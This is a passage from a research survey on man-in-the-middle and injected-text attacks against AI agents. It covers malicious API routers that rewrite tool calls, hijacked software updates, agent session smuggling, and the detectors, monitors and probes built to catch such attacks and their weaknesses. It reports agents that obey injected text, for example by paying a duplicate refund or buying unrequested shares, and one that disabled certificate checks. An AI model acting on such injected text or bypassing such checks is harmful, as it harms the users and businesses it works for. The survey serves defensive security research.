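Suppose an attacker controls the traffic in 1% of workflows, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the agent acts on the altered text in 90% of those. Liu and colleagues' lowest and highest figures for the last step would then put the overall chance of harm between 0.06% and 0.9%. Liu and colleagues excluded attacks on the network, so their range may not apply to messages changed in transit.

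The Agent-in-the-Middle results apply most directly to agents that exchange messages over plain HTTP or without checking certificates. The attacker would have to hold each message while a model rewrites it, but agents often take many seconds to reply anyway, so the delay might go unnoticed.

SIDEL's results also apply to a network attacker who gets past the certificate check between an agent and its model, as an attacker could with Coder's proxy. SSL stripping is less likely to work on that connection because the agent normally starts with a fixed HTTPS address.

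Neither study altered ordinary web pages, which are easier to downgrade. The best available data on attack success rates for those pages comes from research on planted text.

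## How common is the attack outside the laboratory?

Two parts of the attack are well documented outside the laboratory. Some API routers rewrite the tool calls that pass through them, and espionage groups have altered unencrypted traffic from inside networks for years. None of the surveys and incident reports on these practices describes a network attacker redirecting an AI agent through plain HTTP. OWASP's launch post also listed no known case of insecure communication between agents.

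The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that the attack doesn't happen. The attack leaves the website unchanged, so an investigator who visits it later will find nothing wrong. The most similar known practices give a better idea of who could carry out the attack and why they might not bother.

### Routers that rewrite tool calls

For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 API routers. They bought access to 28 from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Nine of the 428 inserted malicious code into tool calls.

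Users had chosen to send their traffic through services like these, so the attackers didn't need a downgrade. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blogger's account of the full paper, explains that the user enters the router's address in place of the model provider's. People use routers to reach several providers with one key, to save money, or to get access in regions where providers restrict it.

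The researchers tested each router by running a coding agent in a sandbox, on their own tasks and some from TerminalBench 2.0, a test of command-line work. They executed every tool call the router returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They counted a router as injecting code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. They also sent planted credentials through the routers and checked whether anyone used them.

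| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under chosen conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted credential for Amazon's cloud service | 0 | 17 |
| Took money using a planted Ethereum key | 0 | 1 |

The two routers in the second row are among the eight in the first. One attacked only after the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when an agent was running without user approval on a project written in Rust or Go. A short test would have missed both, and other routers may attack only under conditions the researchers never met, so nine is a minimum for this sample.

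The overall rate of about 2% doesn't apply to routers in general, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study left out enterprise and invitation-only services. The study also can't show whether paid routers are safer than free ones. Even in a random sample, one case among 28 paid routers would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%.

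### Honest routers and hidden intermediaries

An honest router operator may still send traffic through a dishonest intermediary. For example, a reseller can buy access from a second reseller, who uses a third service to reach the provider. The client sees only the first reseller, but all three can read and change the messages.

Liu and colleagues ran two decoy studies to see how this happens. In the first, they leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups that router operators used. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens, and the traffic included more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a router operator or somebody else had reused the key.

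In the second study, the researchers set up poorly secured relay services on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, these decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 IP addresses. Other people then built the decoys into working routes, which carried about 2 billion tokens. The traffic exposed 99 credentials and 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines.

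The researchers could have inserted commands into all 440 sessions, 401 of which (91%) ran without requiring user approval. This makes the SIDEL results more worrying, because agents in such permissive modes executed every inserted tool call. But people who use cheap resold access may be unusually willing to let agents run unattended, so the 91% may not hold for other users.

Attackers can also take over a router that people have good reason to trust. LiteLLM, open-source software for running one's own router, has more than 240 million Docker Hub downloads according to Fu and colleagues, although this includes repeated and automated downloads. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM that collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Help Net Security reports that the inserted code had access to every request and response on affected systems.

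Accounts differ on how the attackers got in. Liu and colleagues attribute the attack to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package instead of the intended one. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* cites reporting that the attackers stole a token for publishing new versions. It also describes a separate flaw, CVE-2026-84377, which LiteLLM disclosed in August 2026. The flaw let any logged-in user make an affected router send its provider keys to an address the user chose.

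### A later test that found no injected code

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The researchers sent harmless requests about code and software set-up, and screened 3,332 responses for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses. They found no confirmed cases of injected code. If the responses were independent, detectable injection would affect fewer than 0.09% of responses, with 95% confidence.

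This is consistent with the earlier survey. The number of routers matters more than the number of responses, because one dishonest operator can affect thousands of responses. If 1 in 28 routers injected code, as among Liu and colleagues' paid routers, a random sample of 20 would include no such router about 48% of the time ((27/28)^20).

The samples and methods also differed. Wu and colleagues chose services with English interfaces that accepted credit cards or PayPal, which excluded much of the market that Liu and colleagues studied. Wu's team sent standalone requests and didn't execute any tool calls, so an attack that waits for an unattended agent would not have started.

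Wu and colleagues did find other irregularities. In the first round, four routers returned 30 tool calls even though the requests had disabled tools. These calls named only a harmless dummy tool that the researchers had listed, and 24 of them came from one service. No such calls appeared in the second round, 11 to 18 days later.

Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. They may have added their own instructions to the prompt, which could affect an agent without the user seeing them. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was happening or the routers were just counting tokens differently.

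### Three defences on the user's side

Liu and colleagues built a test router called Mine and connected it to four agent programs, including Codex and Claude Code. None of the programs checked whether a tool call matched what the model had produced. All of the altered commands arrived in a valid format, as did 99.6% of the calls with a substituted software package. These figures measure only whether the agents could read the altered calls, which a permission prompt or sandbox might still have blocked.

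The researchers then tested three defences that users can add without help from a model provider. They generated the test data themselves, so the results may not apply to real traffic.

| Defence | Altered command | Substituted package | Conditional attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
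| Log of requests and responses | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

The policy gate blocks any shell command that downloads from an unapproved domain or installs an unapproved package. It needs a list of approved packages as well as approved domains because a router can replace a package name with a near-identical misspelling, and the command will still download from an approved domain.

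The gate's perfect score isn't directly comparable with the 31–44% for Fu and colleagues' allow-list, because the two tests used different attacks. Liu and colleagues' samples all involved a download or an installation, which the gate checks, but many of Fu and colleagues' malicious calls involved neither. The gate failed every time when Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew about it and used an approved domain or a script already on the machine.

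Anomaly screening scores each tool call on features such as risky shell commands and unusually random text. Its false alarms would be a problem in ordinary use. If 1 tool call in 1,000 were malicious, screening 100,000 calls would flag 89 of the 100 malicious ones and about 6,700 harmless ones, so only about 1 warning in 76 would be real. With a stricter limit of 1% false alarms, the screening caught 43.5% of altered commands and almost no substituted packages.

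Investigators can use the log after an attack to identify which sessions a malicious router handled, but it doesn't prevent attacks. Each entry takes only about 1.26 kilobytes. None of the three defences can prove that a tool call came from the model unchanged. Proposals such as the sealed routers in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* are meant to provide that proof.

### Hijacked software updates

The closest known practice to a downgrade attack on an agent is hijacking software updates that programs fetch over plain HTTP. The program asks a server for a small text file that gives the latest version number and a link to the installer. The attacker answers with a forged file, and the program downloads and runs malware. As with an agent, text from the network determines what the software does next, but a model might ignore the text, whereas an updater follows it automatically.

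Volexity, a security company, investigated several such infections in mid-2023 and traced them to an internet provider. A group it calls StormBamboo had altered the provider's DNS responses to send update requests to a server in Hong Kong. The affected programs used insecure connections such as HTTP and didn't properly check the installers' digital signatures. The false DNS responses stopped when the provider restarted parts of its network and took others offline. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Deliver Malware via ISP-Level DNS Poisoning* links the group to China and notes that Volexity hasn't identified the victims.

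Attackers have also intercepted traffic closer to their targets. *PlushDaemon compromises network devices for adversary in the middle attacks*, from the security company ESET, describes a China-aligned group that takes over routers, probably through software flaws or weak passwords, and redirects updates for popular Chinese programs. ESET recorded victims in the United States, Taiwan, China, Hong Kong, New Zealand and Cambodia between 2019 and 2025, including a university in Beijing and a company in the car industry.

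Another group, TheWizards, works from a machine it has already compromised on the local network. The machine sends false IPv6 configuration messages, which let it intercept other machines' traffic (ESET, 2025). In 2024 the group used this method to hijack an update of Tencent QQ, a Chinese messaging program.

Cisco Talos' *Knife cutting the edge* describes DKnife, a set of seven programs that attackers have used on routers since at least 2019. Its control servers were still active in January 2026. The copy Talos obtained contained 185 forged replies for hijacking Android app updates. DKnife can also redirect downloads over HTTP, and its rules can select requests by web address or by user agent, the label a program uses to identify itself. If an AI agent's requests carried a distinctive user agent, an attacker could use the same kind of rule to target them.

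An earlier case that Volexity investigated is even closer to an attack on a browsing agent, because the attackers changed web pages. They used a pop-up message to get users to install a malicious browser update. The attackers' malware ran on a firewall and could return a chosen page over HTTP, limit this to one victim's IP address and stop after a set number of responses. An attacker with that malware could show one agent a false instruction and then restore the real page. Nothing in Volexity's account suggests that anyone has done this.

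### Attackers who meet HTTPS

A campaign by Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group, shows how much certificate checks matter. Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* reports that the group has been changing the DNS settings of home and small-office routers since at least August 2025. Microsoft identified more than 200 affected organisations and 5,000 consumer devices.

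In most cases the group appears to have let connections reach the real service. For a few targets, it redirected connections to its own server, which posed as Outlook on the web and presented an invalid certificate. The group could read the traffic only if the user ignored the certificate warning. Microsoft has seen the group use this access to collect information, but notes that an attacker in the same position could also deliver malware.

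So even a state intelligence group needed someone to ignore a failed check. An agent that turns off verification, as Codex did in Nußer's tests, would make the same mistake.

### How much traffic is exposed

The share of web traffic that still uses plain HTTP limits how often a network attacker can insert text without a certificate error. Thompson and colleagues put that share at roughly 1 in 50 page visits for people using Chrome, which tries to use HTTPS. The share may be higher for agents that follow old links with simple command-line tools.

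The MCP specification permits servers without TLS, but we can't infer from that how many exist. A scan of the public internet could count the servers that answer over plain HTTP, but it would miss those inside company networks, where plain HTTP may be more common. A useful survey would have to measure the connections agents make, since an attacker can't redirect an agent through an unencrypted server that no agent uses.

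### The cost compared with planted text

Planting instructions on a web page is easier, and attackers already do it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. In one, a fake documentation page for a Python library contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. In the other, a site imitating DeBank, a cryptocurrency tracking service, contained instructions for agents to treat the site as genuine. The attackers pushed both sites up the search results so that agents would find them.

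Zscaler tested its own agent on these sites with 26 models, and four made the fraudulent payment. Two others rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but no model did so when it could compare the site with the real one. These attackers needed only a website and some work on its search ranking.

Large scans suggest that malicious instructions are still rare on the web as a whole. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, searched 217 million web responses from the September 2026 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Headers are lines of information that a server sends with a page, and browsers don't normally display them. Andrews found headers meant for AI systems on 7,959 sites but attempted injections on only 30, and 22 of those were pranks. Signals Corps, the security company where Andrews works, also checked files that 113,457 sites provide for AI agents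 and found two injection attempts.

These scans cover only headers and one kind of file, not all page text. They also can't count man-in-the-middle attacks, because the archive's own connections don't pass through a victim's network. They may miss some planted text too, because a site could show hostile text only to particular agents. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot.

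Network attacks are arguably a minor threat because planting text takes little effort and HTTPS protects most web traffic. If a program on the victim's computer accepts unsigned updates over HTTP, an attacker who controls a router or an internet provider can also install malware directly, without relying on a model to follow an instruction.

The opposing argument is that agents work in places where attackers may be able to intercept their traffic. Internal tools and local services may use plain HTTP, and an agent on a laptop may connect through hotel or office Wi-Fi that its user doesn't control. Some HTTPS traffic is vulnerable too, because agents can bypass certificate errors. Even if an operator replaces an insecure updater, the agent may still accept a false page.

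Which method takes less effort depends on whether the attacker cares who the victim is. Suppose any victim will do. If a planted page gets 10,000 visits from agents and 1% obey it, the attack succeeds 100 times. On a hotel network with 50 agents, if a third make an unprotected request and half of those obey, an attacker would succeed about 8 times. The planted page also keeps working unattended.

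If the attacker wants to reach one particular company, and its agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of visiting the planted page, the chance of success falls to 1 in 100,000. An attacker already on that company's network would have a 1 in 6 chance, using the same assumptions as for the hotel. All these numbers are invented, and they leave out the effort of getting onto the network, which may be considerable. The update hijackers made that effort to reach victims they had chosen, which suggests that this attack is more likely to be used for espionage against selected organisations than for mass fraud.

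## Why is a goal change midway through a workflow hard to notice?

An attacker on a target company's network needs the agent to act before anyone notices that its goal has changed. A test case in *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how ordinary such a change can look. A shop's agent had to reconcile refunds with orders, payments and returns. In a normal run, it issued two refunds and noted that a third customer had already received one. In the attacked run, the attacker added a forged summary to the end of the reply to the first refund request, claiming that the third customer's refund had bounced. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against the shop's genuine records, found that they matched, and paid the customer another $3,612.59. In an otherwise complete report, it listed the payment as a problem it had fixed.

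The researchers put the forged summary in a tool's reply, but a man in the middle could add the same text to an unprotected reply. A change like this is hard to notice for seven main reasons. Some apply only to network attacks, and others to any injected text.

### Plain HTTP produces no error

Plain HTTP has no certificate check, so tampering doesn't trigger the error that a failed check would produce. The altered page arrives with the usual success code, and the harness adds its text to the context as it would the real page's.

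The model might recognise the inserted text as an attack, but it often gives no warning even when it doesn't obey. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined injected instructions that agents had read but not carried out. GPT-5.4 openly flagged or rejected 33.2% of them and didn't mention the other 66.8%. The older GPT-4o rejected only 0.7%. An attacker whose first attempt fails can therefore often try again before anyone is warned. If each failure were independent, GPT-5.4 would stay silent through three failed attempts about 30% of the time (0.668³).

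This problem is fairly easy to fix, because the harness can detect which requests use HTTP. It could block them or mark the returned text as unprotected.

### Agents change their plans for good reasons

An agent has to respond to what it finds, so a new subgoal isn't suspicious in itself. If a test fails, a coding agent must look for the cause, and if a flight is full, a travel-booking agent must pick another. Liu, Han and colleagues counted a run as hijacked only if it differed from the normal run of the same task and there was evidence that the planted text had caused the harmful result.

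Attackers can disguise their goals as this kind of adjustment, as Patlan and colleagues did with the chain that began with a recipe search. *AgentLAB* (2026), a test suite for attacks spread over many steps, also adds plausible steps between the user's task and the attacker's. If the user wants a calendar event and the attacker wants an email sent, the inserted text first gives the agent a reason to search the user's email. Sending a message then looks like the natural next step.

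Harmless content can also look like an attack. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) generated 12,536 synthetic agent runs for *AgentDrift*, including 1,500 harmless ones with suspicious wording. In one, an email asks the reader to forward a document to an audit address for approval, but the address belongs to the user's own company. The language model that the researchers used to screen their data misclassified the harmless runs.

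A legitimate change of plan usually comes from a source the user would accept, so software can check where each new recipient or value came from. *ROPE* (2026), a defence based on this idea, stopped all of AgentLAB's multi-step attacks in tests with three agent models. But a man in the middle can make a forged value appear to come from the right source. A check on values may also miss a forged reason. In the refund case, the order, amount and payee were all correct, and only the claim that the money had bounced was false.

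### The goal is rarely in a form that software can check

To check an action against a goal stated in a sentence or two, software would need to know which actions the goal allows, and this often depends on facts the agent hasn't found yet. If the goal is to refund every customer who is owed money, for example, the data determine who those customers are. An attacker who replaces the data with false data can make it appear that another customer is owed money, and the extra refund then passes a correctly performed check against the original goal.

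Researchers who want to check actions have to build the missing record themselves. Liu, Han and colleagues' auditing program first extracts a "task contract" from the user's request, listing the resources, actions, constraints and outputs the user mentioned. Pinjari and Saint-Germain supply the user's contacts and their email domains with every run, because they argue that one can tell whether an action serves the user or the attacker only with such background. This suggests that agents don't normally keep such a record, although neither group surveyed commercial products.

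Some limits don't depend on anything the agent fetches. A shop could require a person's approval for a second refund on any order its own records mark as refunded, and that rule would have stopped the $3,612.59 payment. But someone has to foresee the situation and write the rule, and each rule also slows down legitimate exceptions, such as a second refund issued because the first really did bounce.

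### Checks come at the start and the end

A filter on the user's request won't detect the change, because the request is genuine. A review of the finished work may miss it too, because the agent often completes the user's task as well as the attacker's. Liu, Han and colleagues collected 479 successful attacks on Claude Code and Codex. In 80.8% of them, the agent produced everything the user had asked for, and in the rest it produced an altered or shortened version. The researchers discarded runs in which the agent abandoned the task, so these figures don't measure how often attacks in general leave the work intact.

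Two experiments without that selection give mixed results. When Guo and colleagues trained a model to write injections, its attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 33.3% of the time, and the agent still scored 88.9% on the user's tasks, the same as with no attack. In *ToolHazard*, an attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 63.2% of the time but lowered its score on the user's tasks only from 82.8% to 81.7%. But GPT-4.1's score fell from 78.6% to 41.3% under a different attack, a drop that a user would be more likely to notice.

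Simple monitoring can also miss an attack if the agent later returns to the user's task. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's basic detector caught 88.0% of runs in which every step after the injection served the attacker, but only 8.2% of those in which the agent soon recovered.

The delay between an injection and its effect also makes a goal change hard to notice. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, points out that malicious content often enters through one component and takes effect later in another. About 87% of Liu, Han and colleagues' attacks involved three or more connected steps. A filter that examines each tool result as it arrives has to judge the text before the agent has done anything harmful with it, while a review at the end of the workflow takes place after the money is gone.

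Operators can also check the agent at times other than those two points. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) tested monitors that examine each proposed action before the agent carries it out. With a language model as the monitor, 89% of the harmful runs it caught triggered an alert within three steps of the first violation. The test used synthetic coding runs in which the agent misbehaved without any injected text, so the figure may not apply to a network attack. A final review can also help if the agent reports honestly. The refund agent's report included the extra payment, so a careful reader could have questioned it, but only after the customer had been paid twice.

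### The agent has permission to do what the attacker wants

The refund agent used its normal tool and the shop's own credentials, so security software that looks for stolen passwords or unfamiliar programs would have found neither. In all 479 attacks, the attacker could not change the agent's permissions or call its tools directly, so every harmful action used access the agent already had. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that a combination of actions can also cause harm even when each one is authorised. For example, an agent may have good reason to read customer files and to send email, but doing one after the other can leak the files.

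Narrower permissions would prevent some of this. An agent that only compares suppliers' prices doesn't need access to the company's account records. Narrower permissions help less when the attacker wants the same kind of action as the user, because an agent that handles refunds needs permission to issue them. If the shop had required a person to approve each payment, that person might well have approved the third refund too, because they would have seen a plausible reason and matching records.

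### The attacker can put the real page back

A man in the middle can change a single response, so an investigator who opens the page later may see only the genuine version. The script in Nußer's first test stopped its own redirection, and the firewall malware that Volexity investigated could stop sending false pages after a set number of responses. Neither case shows how long an investigator would need to work out why an agent had acted strangely, and no experiment seems to have measured that.

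The website's owner may still have useful evidence. If the agent's log contains the full text of the page and the site keeps old versions, comparing the logged text with the site's version from that time can reveal the change. This works best for pages that rarely change, such as the documentation for a specific software release. Prices and search results change so often that a mismatch proves little.

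An agent could also get a second copy of an important page through a server on a different network while the task is running. An attacker on the hotel Wi-Fi can't alter what that server downloads, as long as the agent's connection to it is protected.

### The log attributes the attacker's text to the real server

The harness records what it received, so if someone changed a page in transit, the log shows the attacker's text under the real site's address. A person reading the log later may reasonably conclude that the site's owner published the instruction or that someone had broken into the site.

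Automated monitors face the same problem. In Pinjari and Saint-Germain's data, genuine and malicious text appear in the same field of each record, so a monitor can't use the field to tell them apart. Liu, Han and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the agent's log of events. A man in the middle doesn't need to alter it, because the log accurately records what arrived and is wrong only about who wrote it.

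The log is still the best evidence of when the agent changed course and what it had just read. It would be more useful if the harness also recorded whether each response came over HTTPS with a verified certificate. An investigator could then focus on the responses that someone on the network could have changed, though this wouldn't prove that anyone had.

### Step 1 compared with step 40

In a 60-step workflow, text inserted at step 1 can affect 59 later decisions, while text inserted at step 40 can affect only 20. If the attacker has a 5% chance of succeeding at each decision, as assumed for the supplier task, the early insertion would succeed at least once about 95% of the time and the late one about 64%.

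A goal change late in the workflow may be harder to notice than an early one. Users are probably more attentive at the start, when they can still compare the agent's plan with their request. By step 40, the log contains dozens of genuine steps, and the user may have moved on to other work. The published experiments on timing measured whether attacks succeeded but didn't test whether anyone noticed them.

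Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, placed an instruction in each of the first five tool results, one at a time. Guo and colleagues varied the length of the task and the order in which an agent read four sources. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a test of agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, compared instructions in the agent's first screenshot with instructions in later ones.

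| Experiment | What varied | How often the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Rashidi | Tool result with the instruction, first to fifth | 60%, 20%, 10%, 0%, 0% |
| Guo and colleagues, reading order | Source with the instruction, read first to fourth | 6.8%, 3.5%, 5.4%, 4.9% |
| Guo and colleagues, task length | One subtask, two or three, four or five | 23.8%, 12.2%, 10.7% |
| *VPI-Bench* | First screenshot or a later one | More often late with Claude Sonnet 3.5, early with Sonnet 3.7 |

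The steep fall in Rashidi's results occurred mostly because the agent, which ran GPT-4o-mini, often finished before it reached the instruction, not because it became more resistant. None of the 20 tasks needed more than three tools, and 13 of the 20 runs ended before the agent got to the second tool's result. When the agent did read the instruction, it obeyed in 12 of 18 runs at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. These numbers are too small to establish a trend. Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed at any position.

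Guo and colleagues counted only runs in which the agent had read the instruction, so their results don't have this problem. Across 1,440 runs with GPT-5.4, the reading order made little difference, and the margins of error for the four positions overlap. Longer tasks reduced the attack's success, but a longer task doesn't necessarily mean a later insertion, since the agent may still read the instruction early.

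A study of harmless interruptions suggests another reason timing could matter. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave agents missing information at different points in tasks of 6 to 121 actions. In one set of tasks, agents that learned a missing part of the goal 10% of the way through scored 0.78, compared with 0.40 for agents that never learned it. The benefit was much smaller when the information came later, although some of these averages come from very few tasks. Late information about the goal can't improve work the agent has already done. But an attacker who wants one extra payment doesn't need the agent to redo anything, so a late insertion may lose less of its effect.

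The evidence on timing is limited. Most experiments, including the AgentDojo and *ToolHazard* ones described earlier, found that early insertions worked better or that timing made little difference. Only Sonnet 3.5, an old model, was easier to attack late. None of these studies reports a result for text inserted as late as step 40 of 60. Even less is known about longer delays. Among the 116 papers that Chu surveyed, no benchmark tested attacks that build up over several sessions.

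With recent models, the wording may matter more than the timing. Guo and colleagues tried one fixed wording on GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and it succeeded at most 2.6% of the time in any of their three test environments. Liu, Han and colleagues fitted the text to each task and produced 240 successful attacks on Claude Code running Sonnet 5. They kept only attacks that worked, so this doesn't give a success rate, but it does show that a tailored injection can succeed against a model that resists a standard one.

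### Extra turns in a conversation between agents

Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a mid-task attack it calls agent session smuggling. A2A lets two agents converse over several turns, so a remote agent can ask questions before it delivers its answer. The team set up a financial assistant that passed a user's request for market news to a malicious research assistant.

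In the first demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions. While answering them, the financial assistant disclosed the user's conversation history, its own instructions and the details of its tools. In the second, the research assistant sent extra requirements along with its work. The user still got the news summary, but the financial assistant also bought 10 shares that the user hadn't asked for.

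The researchers could see all of this because they used a developer interface that displays every internal step. They expect an ordinary chat window would show only the final reply, though they didn't test this with real users. The financial assistant's log contained the whole exchange. In the first demonstration, 17 entries separated the original request from the final answer. In the second, four did, including the share purchase.

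The attacker here was one of the two endpoints, not a man in the middle, so TLS would have delivered the malicious questions intact. The demonstration doesn't expose a flaw in A2A itself, and Unit 42 had not seen the technique in real attacks.

A man in the middle could probably do something similar on an unprotected A2A connection. The attacker would hold back the honest agent's answer, ask the client extra questions in that agent's name, and then deliver the real answer. The honest agent would have no record of the added turns, so comparing the two agents' logs could reveal them. Unit 42's demonstrations didn't include this version.

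Unit 42 recommends showing users what the agent is doing as it works, and comparing each incoming instruction with a "task anchor" made from the original request. These measures would probably work better against the second attack than the first, because a share purchase is easy to spot when the user asked for news, while a research assistant often has good reason to ask clarifying questions.

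## What can detect or contain the change once altered text has arrived?

Unit 42's task anchor is one way to catch a redirected agent after altered text has reached it. Operators can also scan the text itself, or read the model's internal activity for signs of a new task. Or they can assume some attacks will get through and limit what the agent can do. Researchers designed most of these defences for planted text, and several depend on something a man in the middle can change.

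### Classifiers that scan incoming text

An injection classifier is a small language model trained on harmless prompts and known attacks to distinguish injected instructions from ordinary text. The harness runs the classifier on each tool result before the agent's model sees it. If the classifier's score is above a threshold, the harness removes the text or stops the task.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured how often these classifiers flag harmless tool results and found rates from 0% to over 90%. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool results in AgentDojo, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. A developer who tested it only on web pages would have expected far fewer interruptions.

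Training a classifier to catch more attacks can increase false alarms. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), researchers retrained Prompt Guard 2, Meta's classifier. The retrained version caught 76% to 80% of the attacks hidden in Wikipedia text, but its false-alarm rate on harmless Wikipedia text rose from 0% to 47%. On other kinds of text, the rate stayed at or below 3%.

False facts are harder to catch than instructions. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built 90 test cases in which the attacker changes a decision the task already requires. In one, a marketplace's agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item. The platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer submits evidence for $1,074.99. The attacker may plant an instruction to pay the larger refund, or a false statement that the record authorises that amount or that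 the displayed figure leaves out a repair allowance.

The DRIFT defence includes a filter that uses a language model to remove text that conflicts with the user's request. In tests with two of the agent models, the filter completely removed 78–85% of the texts that demanded an outcome, but only 26–34% of those that misstated the facts or misinterpreted a figure. It removed part of a legitimate result in 1.1–4.8% of runs.

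These cases always leave the agent a genuine record to check. If the connection to the order system is unprotected, a man in the middle could also change the record to match the altered text, and the agent would find no discrepancy.

### How many alerts are real

Suppose a company's agents receive 100,000 responses a day, and an attacker has altered 10 of them. A detector that catches 90% of altered responses and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones would flag 9 altered responses and about 1,000 genuine ones. Only about 1 in 112 alerts would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

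False alarms also add up within a task. If the harness stops whenever the detector flags a response, a 1% false-alarm rate per response would interrupt about 45% of harmless workflows with 60 responses (1 − 0.99⁶⁰).

Operators can reduce this problem by sending flagged text to a slower, more careful model instead of stopping the task. At one second per check, 1,009 alerts a day would take about 17 minutes of computing. If the second model had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 8 real alerts and 10 false ones would remain. But the two models would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the second check would help less than this.

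### Comparing each action with the user's request

As in the SIDEL tests, the harness can send each tool call to a second model for review before the agent carries it out, and block any call that doesn't serve the user's request. In the supplier task, this check should stop the agent from sending account records to a stranger.

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) describes several defenses. Task Shield checks every instruction and tool call against the user's goal. SIEVE first applies fixed rules to the sequence of tools and the origin of each argument, then uses a model to check only the operations that break those rules.

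These checks work poorly when the attacker changes a detail of an action the task needs. The full version of DRIFT compares each call with a plan made from the user's request and asks a model about calls that depart from the plan. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, DRIFT blocked none of the 26 harmful calls from one model and 3 of the 31 from another. An agent settling a refund dispute is supposed to issue a refund, so only the amount was wrong.

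MELON, another defence, makes the comparison by running the agent's model twice. The first run uses the user's real request, and in the second the harness replaces it with an instruction to summarise the first run's tool results. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the tool results and not from the user, so MELON flags it.

A second model that is given only the user's request may block legitimate changes of plan. If it is also given the tool results, the attacker's text can mislead it too, as the forged report of a bounced refund might have done.

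### Reading the model's internal activity

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, proposed looking inside the model for a change of task. Their method, TaskTracker, has four steps:

1. Give the model the user's request alone, with a prompt asking which requests it is about to carry out.
2. Record the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, at the last token of the input.
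3. Repeat this with the retrieved text included, and subtract the first set of activations from the second.
4. Give the difference to a simple classifier, called a probe, that has learned to distinguish clean text from text with an added task.

The probe receives Act(*x*) − Act(*x*₀), where *x*₀ is the user's request and *x* is the request with the retrieved text. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was at least 0.99 on all six models tested. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean text. On a harder internal data set with longer documents and subtler injections, the AUC fell to 0.934 for the one model tested on it, and retraining raised it to 0.989.

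The probe responded about as strongly when the model ignored the inserted instruction as when it obeyed. It can therefore warn an operator about a failed attempt, but an alert doesn't mean the agent obeyed the instruction. The false £2.10 price should be much harder for it to detect, because the price doesn't give the model a new task.

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) later found that a high AUC can be misleading for probes on multi-step agents. A simple formula that used only position in the conversation and text length, with no data from inside the model, scored an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98 on the usual test. Attacks in the training data tended to arrive at certain points and make tool results longer, and the probes had learned those patterns.

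The researchers then tested the probes at the same point in the same task, but without the injection. At the default threshold, standard probes raised a false alarm in a median of 80% of these cases, and in 98% of cases where harmless text had the same formatting as an attack. Adding such examples to the training data reduced the rates to 17% and 11%. With a stricter threshold, the retrained probes caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in familiar applications and 82% of those in new ones.

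This criticism applies less directly to TaskTracker, because its subtraction compares the same conversation before and after the new text. But Abdelnabi and colleagues tested it mostly on questions about short passages, so their results don't show how well it would work at step 40 of a coding task.

Probes need access to activations, so only the model's provider, or an operator who runs an open model, can use them. Kale and Vishwanath note that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool results in many of its products. If a provider sends its warning back with the model's reply, an attacker between the agent and the model can delete the warning.

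### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Developers often test a detector on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead attacked 12 defences with methods that learned from each failure. In their automated search, one language model proposed wordings and tried them on the defended agent. Another scored the results, and the first then wrote new wordings based on the best attempts. Each search ran up to 800 attempts, and the attacker could see the detector's score.

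The table shows their results for agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo. The number of attempts is the median for searches that succeeded.

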